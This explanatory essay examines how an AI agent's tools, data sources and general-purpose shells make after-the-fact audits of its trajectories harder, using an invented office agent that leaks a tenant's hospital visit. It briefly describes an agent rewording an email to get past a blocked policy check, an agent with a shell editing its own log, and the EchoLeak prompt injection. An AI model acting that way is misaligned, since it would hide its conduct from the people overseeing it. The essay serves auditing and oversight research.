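# How the size of an AI agent's action space limits after-the-fact auditing of its trajectories

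## Agents, tools, trajectories and audits

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. A tool is a function that lets the model read, analyse or change something outside itself, such as a database search or a command that sends an email. Companies use agents to fix software, answer customers and handle office work. When an agent does something it should not have done, somebody has to work out what happened. In an after-the-fact audit, auditors reconstruct and judge the agent's behaviour from stored evidence once the run is over.

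Developers have been giving agents more tools, more general tools and access to more data, which may make audits harder. This is difficult to test because long runs are also harder to audit than short ones, and most published measurements vary the length of the run but keep the tools the same.

### An example run

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the program carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a final message. Engineers call this program a harness, and Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, define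 an agent as a model plus a harness.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an office agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it. A day later, the recipient complains that the email gave away private information. The run below adds invented details to this outline. An employee of a boiler installation firm asks the agent to tell Mr Hale, who manages a rented building for another company, when the new boiler for 14 Mill Lane will arrive.

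| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the customer records for "14 Mill Lane" | The tenant's name, phone number and order number, and a note that she has hospital treatment on Thursday mornings |
| 2 | Opens the firm's guidance on writing to outside contacts, in a shared folder | A page with the advice to mention "anything that affects access to the property" |
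| 3 | Queries the courier's tracking service with the order number | Delivery on Thursday between 8 and 12; someone must be in to sign |
| 4 | Searches the mailbox for Mr Hale | His address and two earlier messages |
| 5 | Drafts an email | A saved draft with the delivery time, and a sentence explaining that the tenant will be at the hospital for her treatment, so Mr Hale should let the driver in |
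| 6 | Reopens the draft in the mailbox | The same text |
| 7 | Sends the email | The mail server accepts it |
| 8 | Tells the employee that Mr Hale has the delivery time | The run ends |

Mr Hale then complains that the firm has told him about a stranger's medical treatment.

The agent used six tools here: a record search, a file reader, a courier query, a mailbox reader, a drafting tool and a sending tool. It also drew on four data sources: the customer database, the shared folder, the courier's service and the mailbox. A data source is anything whose content enters the agent's context, which is the text the model is given when it produces its next step.

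A trajectory is the ordered sequence of messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results in one run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as names for the complete record of a run. A company may not keep the complete record, so it helps to have a separate word, log, for what is stored. Developers can largely choose what to log. The EU's AI Act requires logging, but Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that it prescribes no specific fields for tool calls.

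A typical log entry is simple. In Bolin's example, one entry holds the tool's name (shell), the command to print a file, and an identifier, and the next holds the output under the same identifier. OpenAI's *Tracing*, the documentation for its log viewer, includes a recorded run in which a main agent and two helper agents worked for 97 seconds. The log records 11 model responses, 10 tool calls and 252,468 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The models wrote only 2,699 of those tokens. The rest was input, much of it presumably repeated text, because an agent loop feeds the growing prompt back in at each response. The office run, with seven tool calls, is a little smaller than this demonstration and far smaller than the hundreds of calls Bolin thinks an agent could make before handing control back to its user.

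Even a perfect log covers only the transcript of a run. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The message to the employee in step 8 of the office run has the same weakness, because it is true but omits the only important fact about the email.

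### When an audit happens and what it asks

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts checks on agents by how much evidence is available. Before a run, a checker has only the declared configuration and can ask whether the agent has capabilities its task does not need. During a run, the checker sees a growing part of the trajectory and can try to predict failure or catch a fault as it happens, under a limit on false alarms. After the run, the checker has the whole trace and can ask whether the run failed, at which step, and from what kind of fault. *CatchBench* uses "auditing" for all three stages, and an after-the-fact audit belongs to the third.

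Testing before release involves running the agent, but without real users. The boiler firm could have tried its agent on made-up tenants, but it would have caught the problem only if one of them had a medical note on file and the test email went to an outsider. Pustozerova and colleagues make the general point that agents combine tools, services and data while they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during development or testing.

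A live monitor could have caught the offending sentence in time, since it appears in the draft at step 5 and the email is not sent until step 7. The auditor sees all eight steps and Mr Hale's complaint, but cannot unsend the email. Nian and colleagues also stress that nobody can later recreate evidence the system never captured. They argue that monitoring and auditing are less separate than they seem. For example, a check that holds the email for human approval reduces the immediate risk and also leaves a record of the decision for later investigators.

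That investigator's most basic task is to establish what the agent did: which records it opened, what it wrote, what it sent and to whom.

The next question is whether any of this broke a policy, a rule about what the agent may do. Nian and colleagues allow three verdicts: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record does not permit a decision. They consider only rules that a machine can check, such as a ban on using a certain tool without prior approval. Their scheme excludes a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer, because applying it requires a judgement about meaning. The office case requires the same kind of judgement. Suppose the firm forbids sending health details to outsiders. The email never names an illness, so someone has to decide whether "at the hospital for her treatment" counts as a health detail.

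The auditor also wants to know where the inputs came from. The fact about the hospital clearly came from the customer record at step 1. It is less clear what prompted the agent to pass it on, which could have been the guidance page or the courier's demand for a signature. The question matters more when an attacker may be involved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data, a technique known as prompt injection. Public advisories described the flaw but left out the details that would show how and why the agent complied. Ezell and colleagues write that investigators would need the email the agent took in, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning to find this out.

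Knowing every input does not explain why the agent acted as it did, because the inputs do not show how the model interpreted them. Ezell and colleagues draw on the study of human error to sort an agent's mistakes into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. The agent may have overlooked that Mr Hale worked for another company, or it may have recognised this but read "anything that affects access" as covering medical appointments. These mistakes need different fixes, and the email alone does not show which one occurred. The model's written reasoning may help to tell them apart, though Ezell and colleagues warn that such reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. They also say that their categories describe observable behaviour and do not assume a human-like mind.

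The last issue is who is responsible. Candidates could include the employee who made the request, whoever wrote the guidance page, whoever gave the agent access to medical notes, and the company that built the agent. Some relevant facts may be missing from the log. In an example from Ezell and colleagues, a browser agent's log consists of screenshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data-collection terms in an earlier session.

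In their position paper, Nian and colleagues treat what happened, whether it was compliant and who was responsible as the core questions of an audit. They also require that the auditor can recover the context of each action and that nobody has tampered with the record. They acknowledge that they have not carried out a complete audit of this kind on a deployed system.

### The action space

An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take. It is roughly defined by the agent's tools, as Stein (2026) holds in *How are AI agents used?*, but it also depends on the arguments those tools accept, the agent's permissions and the systems it can reach. In one of Stein's examples, ChatGPT can access a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser tool if it has the user's login, or through a tool that runs code if it has the right access tokens. The last two routes depend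 on credentials as much as on tools.

An agent's action space can change during a run. Bolin notes that the outside servers that supply some of Codex's tools can change which tools they offer in the middle of a conversation.

Stein describes several ways in which an action space widens. Perception tools only read data and reasoning tools only analyse it, but action tools let an agent change something in the world. A general-purpose tool, such as a browser or a shell (a tool that runs any command typed into it), gives the agent access to an unrestricted environment, whereas a narrow one might only look up tickets on one website. Some tools also support higher-stakes work. Stein measures the stakes by giving each tool the score of the occupation it supports, taken from a survey in which US workers rated the consequences of their decisions. This measure is crude because, as Stein observes, tools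 for high-stakes occupations typically support the less risky parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions.

Stein collected 177,436 public tools from servers that use the Model Context Protocol, the dominant open standard for connecting tools to agents. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of action tools in use rose from 27% to 65%, and the share of general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50%.

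"Use" here means downloads, which were available for about a fifth of the servers. Stein credits each download to every tool on the server, though a download doesn't show that an agent ever called any of them. The total number of tools is a lower bound because it excludes tools that companies keep private. A language model sorted the tools into categories. Human experts agreed with it 81% of the time on whether a tool perceives, reasons or acts, but only 72% of the time on whether it is general or narrow, so the shift towards action tools is the more reliable of the two findings. These findings also describe the supply of tools across the whole field. The number of public tools grew about 36-fold in the year to February 2026, but this doesn't mean that any single agent now has 36 times as many.

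### Why the number of tools is a poor measure

An agent with fewer tools can have a much larger action space, so the number of tools is an unreliable measure of it. The tool list that Bolin prints for Codex includes a shell tool, which takes any command, and a weather tool, which takes a latitude and a longitude. Each counts as one tool. If a single shell with the same credentials and network access replaced the office agent's six tools, the agent could still do everything in the table. It could also copy the whole customer database, empty the mailbox, or write and run a new program.

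A useful measure of an action space would count the different kinds of effect that calls can have, but there is no standard way to count them. Counting possible calls instead of tools does not fix the measure, because the weather tool accepts a vast number of coordinate pairs and every call just fetches a forecast.

Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven systems, nearly all of them coding agents, and found built-in tool sets ranging from one tool to more than 109. The agent with one tool, Mini-SWE-Agent, has roughly 100 lines of code and does all its work through a shell. Its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software problems, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The developers reported these scores themselves, with different models and at different dates, so the scores can't be used to rank the systems, but they do show that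 an agent with one general tool can handle the same sort of work as an agent with dozens.

Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, counted the tools in thirteen open-source coding agents and found between 0 and 37 in each. In Aider, which has none, the user does the navigating. Rombaut found the same four capabilities (reading, searching, editing and executing code) in every agent that lets the model act on its own, however many tools the developers had divided them into.

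Even the number of tools an agent has depends on what one counts. Barbaste and colleagues report that one agent, Pi, has seven tools but offers the model only four by default. Another, Hermes, has 69 and shows the model a different selection on each platform. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 43 but loads only a core set at the start, and the model searches for the rest when it needs them.

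Auditors also learn less from the name of a general-purpose tool. Stein concedes that tool tracking cannot meaningfully classify what agents do with such tools. At step 7 of the office run, an auditor can tell from the sending tool's name that an email went out. If the agent had worked through a shell, the tool name would be "shell" at every step, and the auditor would have to read the commands.

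## Why more tools and data sources could make a trajectory harder to audit

An auditor reads the trajectory, and tools the agent never called don't appear in it. If the boiler firm had given its agent 94 more tools and the agent had still made the same seven calls, the record of the run would be identical. The extra tools would therefore not obviously make the run harder to audit.

Agents are given tools they don't need. In the tests behind *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), every agent had 29 tools in five categories, but no task required the web tools or the tools for git, a system that tracks changes to code. In *Sparsity Is Necessary*, Majumdar (2026) builds a mathematical theory on the same pattern, assuming that only a few tools in a large catalogue matter for a fixed mix of tasks. With some further assumptions, Majumdar proves that the experience needed to learn which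 tools matter grows only with the logarithm of the catalogue's size. Going from 10 tools to 10,000 would then multiply the experience needed by about four, if the number of useful tools stayed the same.

Majumdar's result concerns learning to choose tools and describes typical runs. Auditors often look at a run because something unusual happened, and such a run may well involve a tool the agent rarely uses.

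Unused tools can also add to the auditor's work directly. The auditor has to rule them out before claiming that something did not happen, and has to compare an odd action with the agent's alternatives. Both judgements require knowing what each tool does.

### Showing that something did not happen

After Mr Hale's complaint, the firm will want to know whether the agent sent the tenant's details to anyone else. The auditor can show that it did by finding a single call, but to show that it didn't, the auditor has to know every route by which the details could have left the firm and have a complete log of each.

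With the original six tools, an auditor checking whether the agent disclosed information to outsiders only has to look at calls to the sending tool, which can email people, and the courier query, which passes text to an outside company. A calendar tool would add another route, because an invitation can carry a note. Stein lists a Google Workspace server that can change permissions as well as send emails, so an agent could disclose a folder's contents by sharing it with an outsider, without emailing anyone. With a shell, the routes are too varied to list in advance. The auditor has to consider all of these routes even if the agent used none of them.

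The chance of a gap in the logs also grows with the number of routes. Suppose, for illustration, that the firm has a 99% chance of holding a complete log for any one route, and that gaps occur independently. The chance that every log is complete is then about 90% with ten routes (0.99 to the power of 10) and about 37% with a hundred. Real gaps are probably related, so the real figures would differ. For example, one misconfigured server could lose the records of all its tools at once.

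An automatic check has the same weakness if it covers only some of the routes. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong number 15% of the time. One of their detectors counted a result as re-checked only if the agent called the calculator again with the same expression. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. The agent carried on with 6, without mentioning the error, and got the right answer. It didn't call the calculator again, so the detector recorded no re-check.

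This was accurate about calculator calls, but anyone who read it as "the agent accepted the calculator's answer" would have been wrong, because the model could also do the sum itself, which leaves no tool call. Such silent corrections made up between 10% and 85% of the errors whose effect Adeniji and colleagues could trace. When people reviewed the runs, their agreement with the re-check labels was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A label such as "no re-check" can therefore mislead when a detector covers only one of the two ways to re-check, although the finding does not show how the problem grows with more tools, since these agents had only one.

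### Knowing the alternatives and what the tools do

Whether an action was reasonable often depends on what else the agent could have done. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to move a dentist appointment to 4 pm, where the right approach is to search for the event and then update it. Suppose an auditor finds that the agent instead created a new event and deleted the old one. If the agent had an update tool, this was a clumsy choice that may have lost the notes attached to the original, but the same trajectory would be sensible if it had no such tool.

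The same could happen with the office run. If the firm had also given its agent a tool that sends outside contacts a standard notice containing only a delivery date and time, the agent's decision to write a free-form email would look considerably worse, even though every step in the table would be the same.

This is why *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) shows its reviewers the definitions of all the available tools. The reviewers are language models that score the tool calls another model proposes for a request. When they have no reference answer, they have to infer the right calls from the request and the tool definitions. An auditor of a real incident is usually in this position, because nobody has written down in advance what the agent should have done.

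An auditor also needs the tool definitions to judge the calls the agent did make. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in harmless trajectories, including several types involving the definitions. In one type, a tool's description contradicts its name, so "delete_user" is described as adding a user. In another, the tool list contains an outdated payment tool next to the current one, and the agent calls the outdated one. In a third, the description of an amount no longer specifies the currency. An auditor who reads only the call will see nothing wrong in any of these cases.

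Chen and colleagues asked language models to identify which of twelve faults, if any, each trajectory contained. The models often scored below 20% on mismatched descriptions and similar faults in the tools' interfaces, while the best were nearly perfect at spotting leaked passwords and keys. Many of the models were small, such as GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-14B, and stronger reviewers may do better. Models that were better at handling structured data tended to score higher (a correlation of about 0.8), but scores had almost no correlation with resistance to harmful requests. This suggests that much of the difficulty lay in reading the definitions and calls correctly, before judging safety.

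Auditors mostly have to learn tool definitions once per tool set, so someone who audits a hundred runs of the same office agent can learn its tools once. If the tools keep changing, as they can even within a single Codex conversation, the auditor has to keep learning new definitions.

### Counting the combinations

The table gives a rough idea of how these burdens could grow, using simple counts to compare the office agent's six tools with sets of 10 and 100.

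| | 6 tools | 10 tools | 100 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits needed to name the tool at one step | 2.6 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Ordered pairs of different tools | 30 | 90 | 9,900 |
| Ordered triples of different tools | 120 | 720 | 970,200 |

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If each call is equally likely to use any of *T* tools, identifying the tool takes log₂ *T* bits, and identifying every tool in a run of *n* calls takes *n* log₂ *T* bits. A run of 100 calls takes 332 bits with 10 tools and 664 bits with 100 tools, so having ten times as many tools doubles the total. A run of 1,000 calls with 10 tools takes 3,322 bits, ten times the total for 100 calls. The number of possible tool sequences grows much faster than the number of bits, but the auditor reads only the sequence that occurred.

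*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) uses the same logarithm to measure how well a program shortlists tools for an agent. The score is log₂ of the ratio of the success rate to the rate expected from random choice. A program that always picked the one right tool would score 4.3 bits with 20 tools and 11.7 bits with 3,251, the size of the largest catalogue used in the paper. In one experiment, a program trained to choose the length of the shortlist scored 2.75 bits with 20 candidate tools and 4.36 bits with 100, so a fivefold increase in tools added less than two bits. These scores measure the difficulty of choosing a tool. The auditor has an easier task, because the agent's log normally records which tool it chose.

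Tool names are also a small part of what the auditor reads. If an agent has only a shell, naming the tool takes no bits, while a 40-character command can carry up to 263 bits if each character is one of the 95 that a standard keyboard can type. Real commands are more predictable than random characters, so they carry less, but the arguments still usually hold much more information than the tool name.

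Some rules restrict the order in which an agent uses two tools. For example, the boiler firm might forbid its agent to email an outsider after opening a record that contains health details. This rule has the form "no B after A", where A is the record search and B is the sending tool. With *T* tools there are *T*(*T* − 1) ordered pairs of different tools, and such a rule could in principle apply to any of them. A rule can also involve three tools, such as a ban on reading a record, copying it to a file and then uploading the file. There are *T*(*T* − 1)(*T* − 2) ordered triples of different tools, which is why the row for triples in the table grows so quickly.

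Data sources add a different kind of combination, because an auditor worried about leaks may ask whether anything from a given source reached a given destination. The number of such questions is the number of sources multiplied by the number of destinations. The office agent read four sources and passed text to two outside parties, Mr Hale and the courier, so the auditor would have eight questions. If the firm doubled both the sources and the destinations, there would be 32.

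These are all upper bounds on the number of combinations that may need checking. The seven calls in the office run would contain only 21 ordered pairs of calls even if the agent had 100 tools and 9,900 possible pairs of tools. Most pairs are also harmless and need no rule, such as searching the mailbox and then checking the courier's website.

Rules can also cover groups of tools. If 5 of the 100 tools read health data and 3 others send messages outside the firm, one rule covers all 15 combinations. A program can check the rule in one pass through the log by noting when the agent first calls one of the 5 and flagging any later call to one of the 3. To write the rule, somebody has to sort all 100 tools into groups. That work grows in proportion to the number of tools, much more slowly than the number of pairs does.

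These counts don't measure how much work an audit takes. Checking one pair might take a microsecond for a program or an afternoon for a lawyer, and the order of two calls doesn't show whether information passed from the first to the second. The counts are least useful for a shell, because they treat it as one tool even though it can run many different commands.

### Four variables that studies run together

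The number of tools available to an agent is easy to confuse with how many of them it used, how many data sources it read, and how many steps it took. The office agent had six tools, used all six, read four sources and finished in eight steps. When a firm gives its agent harder jobs, all four numbers will probably rise together. If audits then take longer, any of the four could be the cause.

Babu and Iyer ran four models on the same 102 tasks in a simulated office, showing them either all 100 tools at every step or only the one tool needed next. The success rate was 83% with all the tools and 99% with one, and wrong tool calls fell from 1.25 per task to 0.01. However, the program that hid the other 99 tools had already picked the right one, so the models had little left to decide. When Babu and Iyer instead showed the five tools whose descriptions best matched the request, the success rate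 was 61%, lower than with all 100, so choosing the right tools mattered more than showing fewer.

The effect also depended heavily on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku went from 48% to 94%, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task with all 100 tools visible. Both models are old, and a long tool list may affect current agents less. Babu and Iyer suggest that a short list makes an agent easier to audit, but they measured only how well the agents performed.

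The same experiment shows how tools can affect an audit indirectly. A confused agent makes more wrong calls, which gives the auditor more to explain. Wang and Woisetschläger (2026) similarly argue in *Agentic Performance at the Edge* that an overly broad action space makes trajectories more variable and lets errors cascade. They kept their own tool set small for this reason but did not test the claim.

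In *ToolMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the effect of the number of tools from the effect of trajectory length. They turned the steps of worked mathematics solutions into tools, and gave models the tools each problem needed plus 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50 others. They also recorded how many dependent steps each problem required. Accuracy fell as the number of steps rose, even with no unnecessary tools. Extra tools that resembled the right ones lowered accuracy further, especially on problems with many steps, but the number of steps had the larger effect.

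Five extra tools hardly affected the three most capable models in that study. GPT-5 scored 99.2% with and without them, but it called a tool on only about 4% to 5% of the problems. Claude-4.6 called one on about two-thirds of the problems, and its score fell only from 98.4% to 97.8%. It also scored 97.8% when Choi and colleagues removed the right tools and left only five others, so it evidently did not need the right tools for most of the problems. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how a strong agent copes with a large tool set when it has to use the tools.

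In *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025), accuracy fell as tasks required more tools, most steeply between three tools and five. The number of tools is confounded with run length, since a run that uses five different tools has at least five calls.

*Eta Given Delta* (2026) tested two models on software faults, over 150 runs in total, with access to system logs, team discussions and feature specifications. Removing the discussions and specifications did not significantly change the models' accuracy, but then removing the logs lowered it noticeably. One explanation the study offers is that discussions and specifications can mislead an agent, because colleagues may have misread the fault and specifications go out of date. An auditor would have to read the misleading discussion too, at least if the agent had acted on it, so the number of sources may matter less than what is in them.

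### The lack of a direct test

All of these experiments measured how well agents perform. No published study appears to have varied an agent's tool set while holding the tasks and the length of the runs fixed, and measured how accurately or quickly reviewers judge the trajectories. The claim that more tools make audits harder rests on the arguments above and a few closely related studies.

*AgentJudgeBench* is probably the nearest study. It has 3,808 records with 8 to 19 tools each, and it used six language models as reviewers. Verma and colleagues made each request more ambiguous while keeping the task and the correct sequence of tool calls the same. They then compared the reviewers' scores with those of a rule-based program that knew the correct sequence. On the most ambiguous requests, without a reference answer, all six reviewers had agreement rates with the program between 77% and 82%.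 These rates aren't the share of trajectories judged correctly, because the measure gives partial credit for near misses.

Larger reviewer models did little better than smaller ones, which suggests that the reviewers lacked information. This fits the argument that when a request leaves several courses of action open, a reviewer cannot tell from a list of tools which one was right. But the experiment varied the ambiguity of the requests, not the number of tools. Comparing records with 8 tools to records with 19 would not isolate the effect of the tools either, because the records also contain different tasks. The ambiguous requests may also have led the agents to propose different calls, so the reviewers may not have been judging the same work each time.

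Chen and colleagues found that their reviewing models did as well or better on longer trajectories than on short ones. They suggest that in short trajectories the tool definitions take up most of the text and distract from the agent's behaviour. If this is right, a long list of unused tools would do the most harm to the review of short trajectories. They did not test this by changing the tool list while keeping the trajectory the same.

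In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), three language models classified 150 failed runs by type of failure, without knowing which version of the tool definitions each agent had used. At least two of the three agreed on 88% of the runs. For the five types of failure they could recognise, their majority label matched the automatic label 77% of the time. Both figures pool runs from the different versions of the definitions. Separate figures for each version would be informative, although the runs themselves would still differ between versions.

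The three models never chose the other two types of failure, which accounted for 45 of the 150 automatic labels. Those types depended on technical flags that the study had removed from the records. Any test of reviewers has to distinguish faults they overlooked from faults they could not have seen.

### An experiment that would separate the variables

A better experiment would plant faults in recorded trajectories, so that the experimenters know the right answers. *trajectory-judge* (2026) uses labels from planted faults and also marks whether the evidence of each fault reaches the reviewer. The office run would be suitable, with the sentence about the hospital as the fault and a version without that sentence as the control.

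To test the effect of available tools, the experimenters would give different reviewers the same trajectory with a list of 10, 30 or 100 tool definitions. Each longer list should contain the shorter ones, as in *ToolMATH*. Since the trajectory stays the same, differences in accuracy or time must come from the list, apart from chance differences between reviewers. The experimenters would have to check that the added tools do not change the right verdict. For example, a tool for sending standard delivery notices could change it by making the free-form email harder to excuse. Tools like that belong in a separate condition that tests how well reviewers take alternatives into account.

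The other variables need small edits to the trajectory:

- For tools used, the same lookups could go through one search tool or through four, with the same number of calls and the same results.
- For data sources read, the same text could come from one shared folder or from eight different systems.
- For length, the experimenters could add harmless calls to tools and sources that already appear in the run.

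Testing these changes together would show whether they make each other worse, as steps and similar tools did for the agents in *ToolMATH*. No reviewer should see two versions of the same run, because they would remember the fault. The set should also include long runs without faults and short runs with them, so that reviewers can't use length to guess whether a run has a fault. *AJ-Bench* (2026) does this in its tests of reviewing models by choosing successful runs with many steps and failed runs with few.

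For each run, reviewers would answer questions such as "Did the agent email Mr Hale?" and "Did it send the tenant's details to anyone else?" The first is about an email the agent sent, but answering the second may require reviewers to establish that the details went to no one else. If the argument about absence is right, a longer tool list should slow down answers to the second question and barely affect the first. If reviewers answered both as quickly and accurately with 100 tools as with 10, unused tools would matter much less than argued in this section.

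Such an experiment would still leave out the wrong turns that agents take when they have too many tools to choose from. To include those, the experimenters would have to let agents attempt the same tasks afresh with each tool set and give reviewers the resulting trajectories. The difference in review time would then show the full effect of the extra tools. Subtracting the difference found with fixed trajectories would roughly estimate how much of that effect came from changes in the agent's behaviour.

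## What agent logs record and what they leave out

The experiment proposed above gives every reviewer a complete trajectory. After a real incident, auditors have only what the company's software stored.

### A usable record of one tool call

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a format for agent records. The table adapts it to step 7 of the office run, in which the agent emailed Mr Hale.

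| Field | What the record of step 7 would hold | What an auditor could not settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | The office agent, acting for the employee who made the request | Who set the action in motion |
| Tool and version | The email sender, version 3 | What the call did, if the tool has changed since |
| Arguments | Mr Hale's address and the full text of the email | Whether the tenant's details were in it |
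| Result | The mail server's acceptance | Whether the email left the firm |
| Approval | "None", or who approved the draft and when | Whether anyone agreed to the disclosure |
| Time | 10:42:07 | The order of events across different systems |
| Links to earlier steps | Address from step 4, text from step 5 | Where the contents came from |

The Codex log entries described earlier hold the tool, the arguments and the result. Logs are more likely to omit approvals and times. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study that replayed recorded agent runs through a program that checks rules about sequences of events. The records rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action. It caught most of the attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs. All the runs came from research benchmarks, and companies may keep more complete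 logs of real runs.

A plain "yes" in the approval field may not be enough, because an agent that retries a step or resumes after a crash can use one approval several times. If the employee approved the email to Mr Hale once and the agent then sent two versions of it, both log entries could point to the same approval. Shah and Kathrotia therefore also record how many times the agent has used each approval.

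When the software writes a log entry also affects what the entry can show. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging standard, requires each record to state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. An entry written after an agent sends an email can show that the email went out, but not that anything checked it first.

The field that links steps is the hardest to fill in. In Sharif's format, each record must point to the one immediately before it, which fixes the order of events. The record for step 7 would point to step 6, where the agent reopened the draft, but the fact about the hospital came from step 1. To trace the fact to its source, an auditor needs provenance, a record of which inputs each action depended on.

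### Coverage, fidelity and rules that nobody can check

Nian and colleagues define measures for how much of a run a log preserves. Their *action coverage rate* is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. *Record fidelity* is the average share of necessary fields recorded for the actions that do appear.

Suppose an auditor needs four fields for each of the seven tool calls in the office run: the tool, its arguments, the result and the time. A log with only the tool's name and the time of every call would have coverage of 7/7, or 100%, and fidelity of 2/4, or 50%. The auditor could tell from it that the agent sent an email but not what the email said. A log with only a complete entry for step 7 would have coverage of 1/7, or 14%, and fidelity of 100%. The auditor could read the offending sentence but could not tell where the agent had learned about the hospital.

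Calculating coverage requires knowing how many relevant actions took place. Developers can know this when they test a logging system on a run they control, but an auditor who has only the log usually can't. Coverage is therefore more useful for designing logs than for judging one after an incident.

A single action can also be misleading without the steps around it, such as retries, approvals and handovers. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks the agent's first email. The agent then changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log holds only the final email, the auditor can't tell whether nothing was blocked or the agent worked around the check.

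Nian and colleagues measure both the share of phases that the log covers and the total size of the missing phases, because a log that covers 90% of phases may lack one step or a thousand. They concede that neither measure distinguishes a retry that never happened from one that went unlogged. Software could remove this ambiguity by marking the start and end of every phase.

Their most useful result is that nobody can decide from a log whether an agent complied with a rule if any one field the rule requires is missing from the records of all the steps that could help to decide it. This follows from their definition of a verdict, which requires every such field to appear somewhere in those records.

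Nian and colleagues admit that this is "not a deep result", but it means that logging more events in the same format doesn't help an auditor who needs information the format leaves out. Suppose the boiler firm forbids its agent to email outsiders without an employee's approval, and the agent's log has no field for approvals. The auditor can't decide whether the email to Mr Hale broke the rule, and will have the same problem with every later email to an outsider.

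The definition is slightly stricter than practice requires. If an agent emailed only colleagues during a run, it followed the rule whether or not the log records approvals. A missing field therefore prevents a verdict only on runs where the verdict depends on that field, but those runs are also the most likely to lead to complaints.

An auditor can check a rule about two tools only if both have usable records. With six tools, each tool appears in 10 of the 30 ordered pairs counted in the previous section. With 100 tools, each appears in 198 of the 9,900 pairs. One tool with a poor log can therefore prevent an auditor from checking more rules in a large tool set, though a smaller share of the total.

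All of this assumes that nobody has altered the log. Nian and colleagues grade the protection of logs in four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. An append-only log prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. In a hash-chained log, each entry also contains a short fingerprint computed from the one before, so a change to one entry breaks the chain. Digital signatures, the top level, let an outsider verify the log without trusting the system that produced it. A signature added later can't rule out changes made before the log was signed.

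Whether an agent can edit its own log also depends on its action space. An agent that can only look up records and send emails cannot, but an agent with a shell may be able to if the log is in a folder it can write to. Shah and Kathrotia keep the log in a separate store that the agent cannot modify.

### How a larger action space creates gaps

Narrow tools usually produce one log entry per call, but the entries may be scattered across systems. The office agent's six tools connect to four systems, one of which belongs to the courier. Each system may have its own log format, clock and deletion date. Nian and colleagues point out that when several vendors are involved, no single party may hold the complete trace. Each new vendor adds another log that the auditor has to obtain, interpret and match with the others.

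General-purpose tools cause the opposite problem, because a single log entry can contain many actions. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to find the fabricated references in a bibliography. In one step, the agent ran a few lines of code that looked up a series of titles in Crossref, a database of publications. The log records this as one action, however many lookups the code made. Helper scripts leave even less information, because the log shows the command that ran the script but not the files the script read, the programs it started or the servers it contacted.

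If an agent executes a script it wrote earlier in the same run, the log should contain the script's text, and a patient auditor can work out what the script could do. The script's actual effects may also depend on the data it processed. If the script was already on the machine, its text may not be in the log.

Some agents write code that calls their other tools and passes only the final result to the model. Suppose the office agent had written a program that searched the customer records, queried the courier and returned only "Thursday, 8 to 12". The model would never have received the note about the hospital, so it could not have repeated it, which would probably have protected the tenant. But an auditor with only the transcript could not tell which parts of her record the program had read, or whether it had copied them elsewhere. Developers can make this possible to check by logging every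 call the program makes, whether or not the model receives the result.

Helper agents can hide the origin of information in a similar way. If the office agent had asked a helper to find out what Mr Hale needed to know, and the helper had replied with a sentence about the hospital, the office agent's transcript would contain that sentence but not the customer record it came from. Nian and colleagues describe a gap in the other direction. Their example log shows that a helper called an outside service but not that another agent had given it the task, so the auditor can't see who started the work.

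Context compaction creates a further gap during long runs, when the software replaces earlier parts of the agent's context with a summary so that the run can continue. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, compaction preserved on average only 17% of the constraints users had set.

Suppose the employee had told the office agent at the start to say nothing about the tenant herself, but a summary of the conversation dropped this instruction before the agent wrote the email. The agent would appear to have ignored the instruction if the firm had kept only the original conversation, and never to have received it if the firm had kept only the shortened context. To see what went wrong, the auditor needs both versions and a record of when one replaced the other.

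Long trajectories are the main cause of compaction, but data sources also contribute. Shah and Kathrotia note that one large result, such as a long web page, can fill the context and trigger compaction early.

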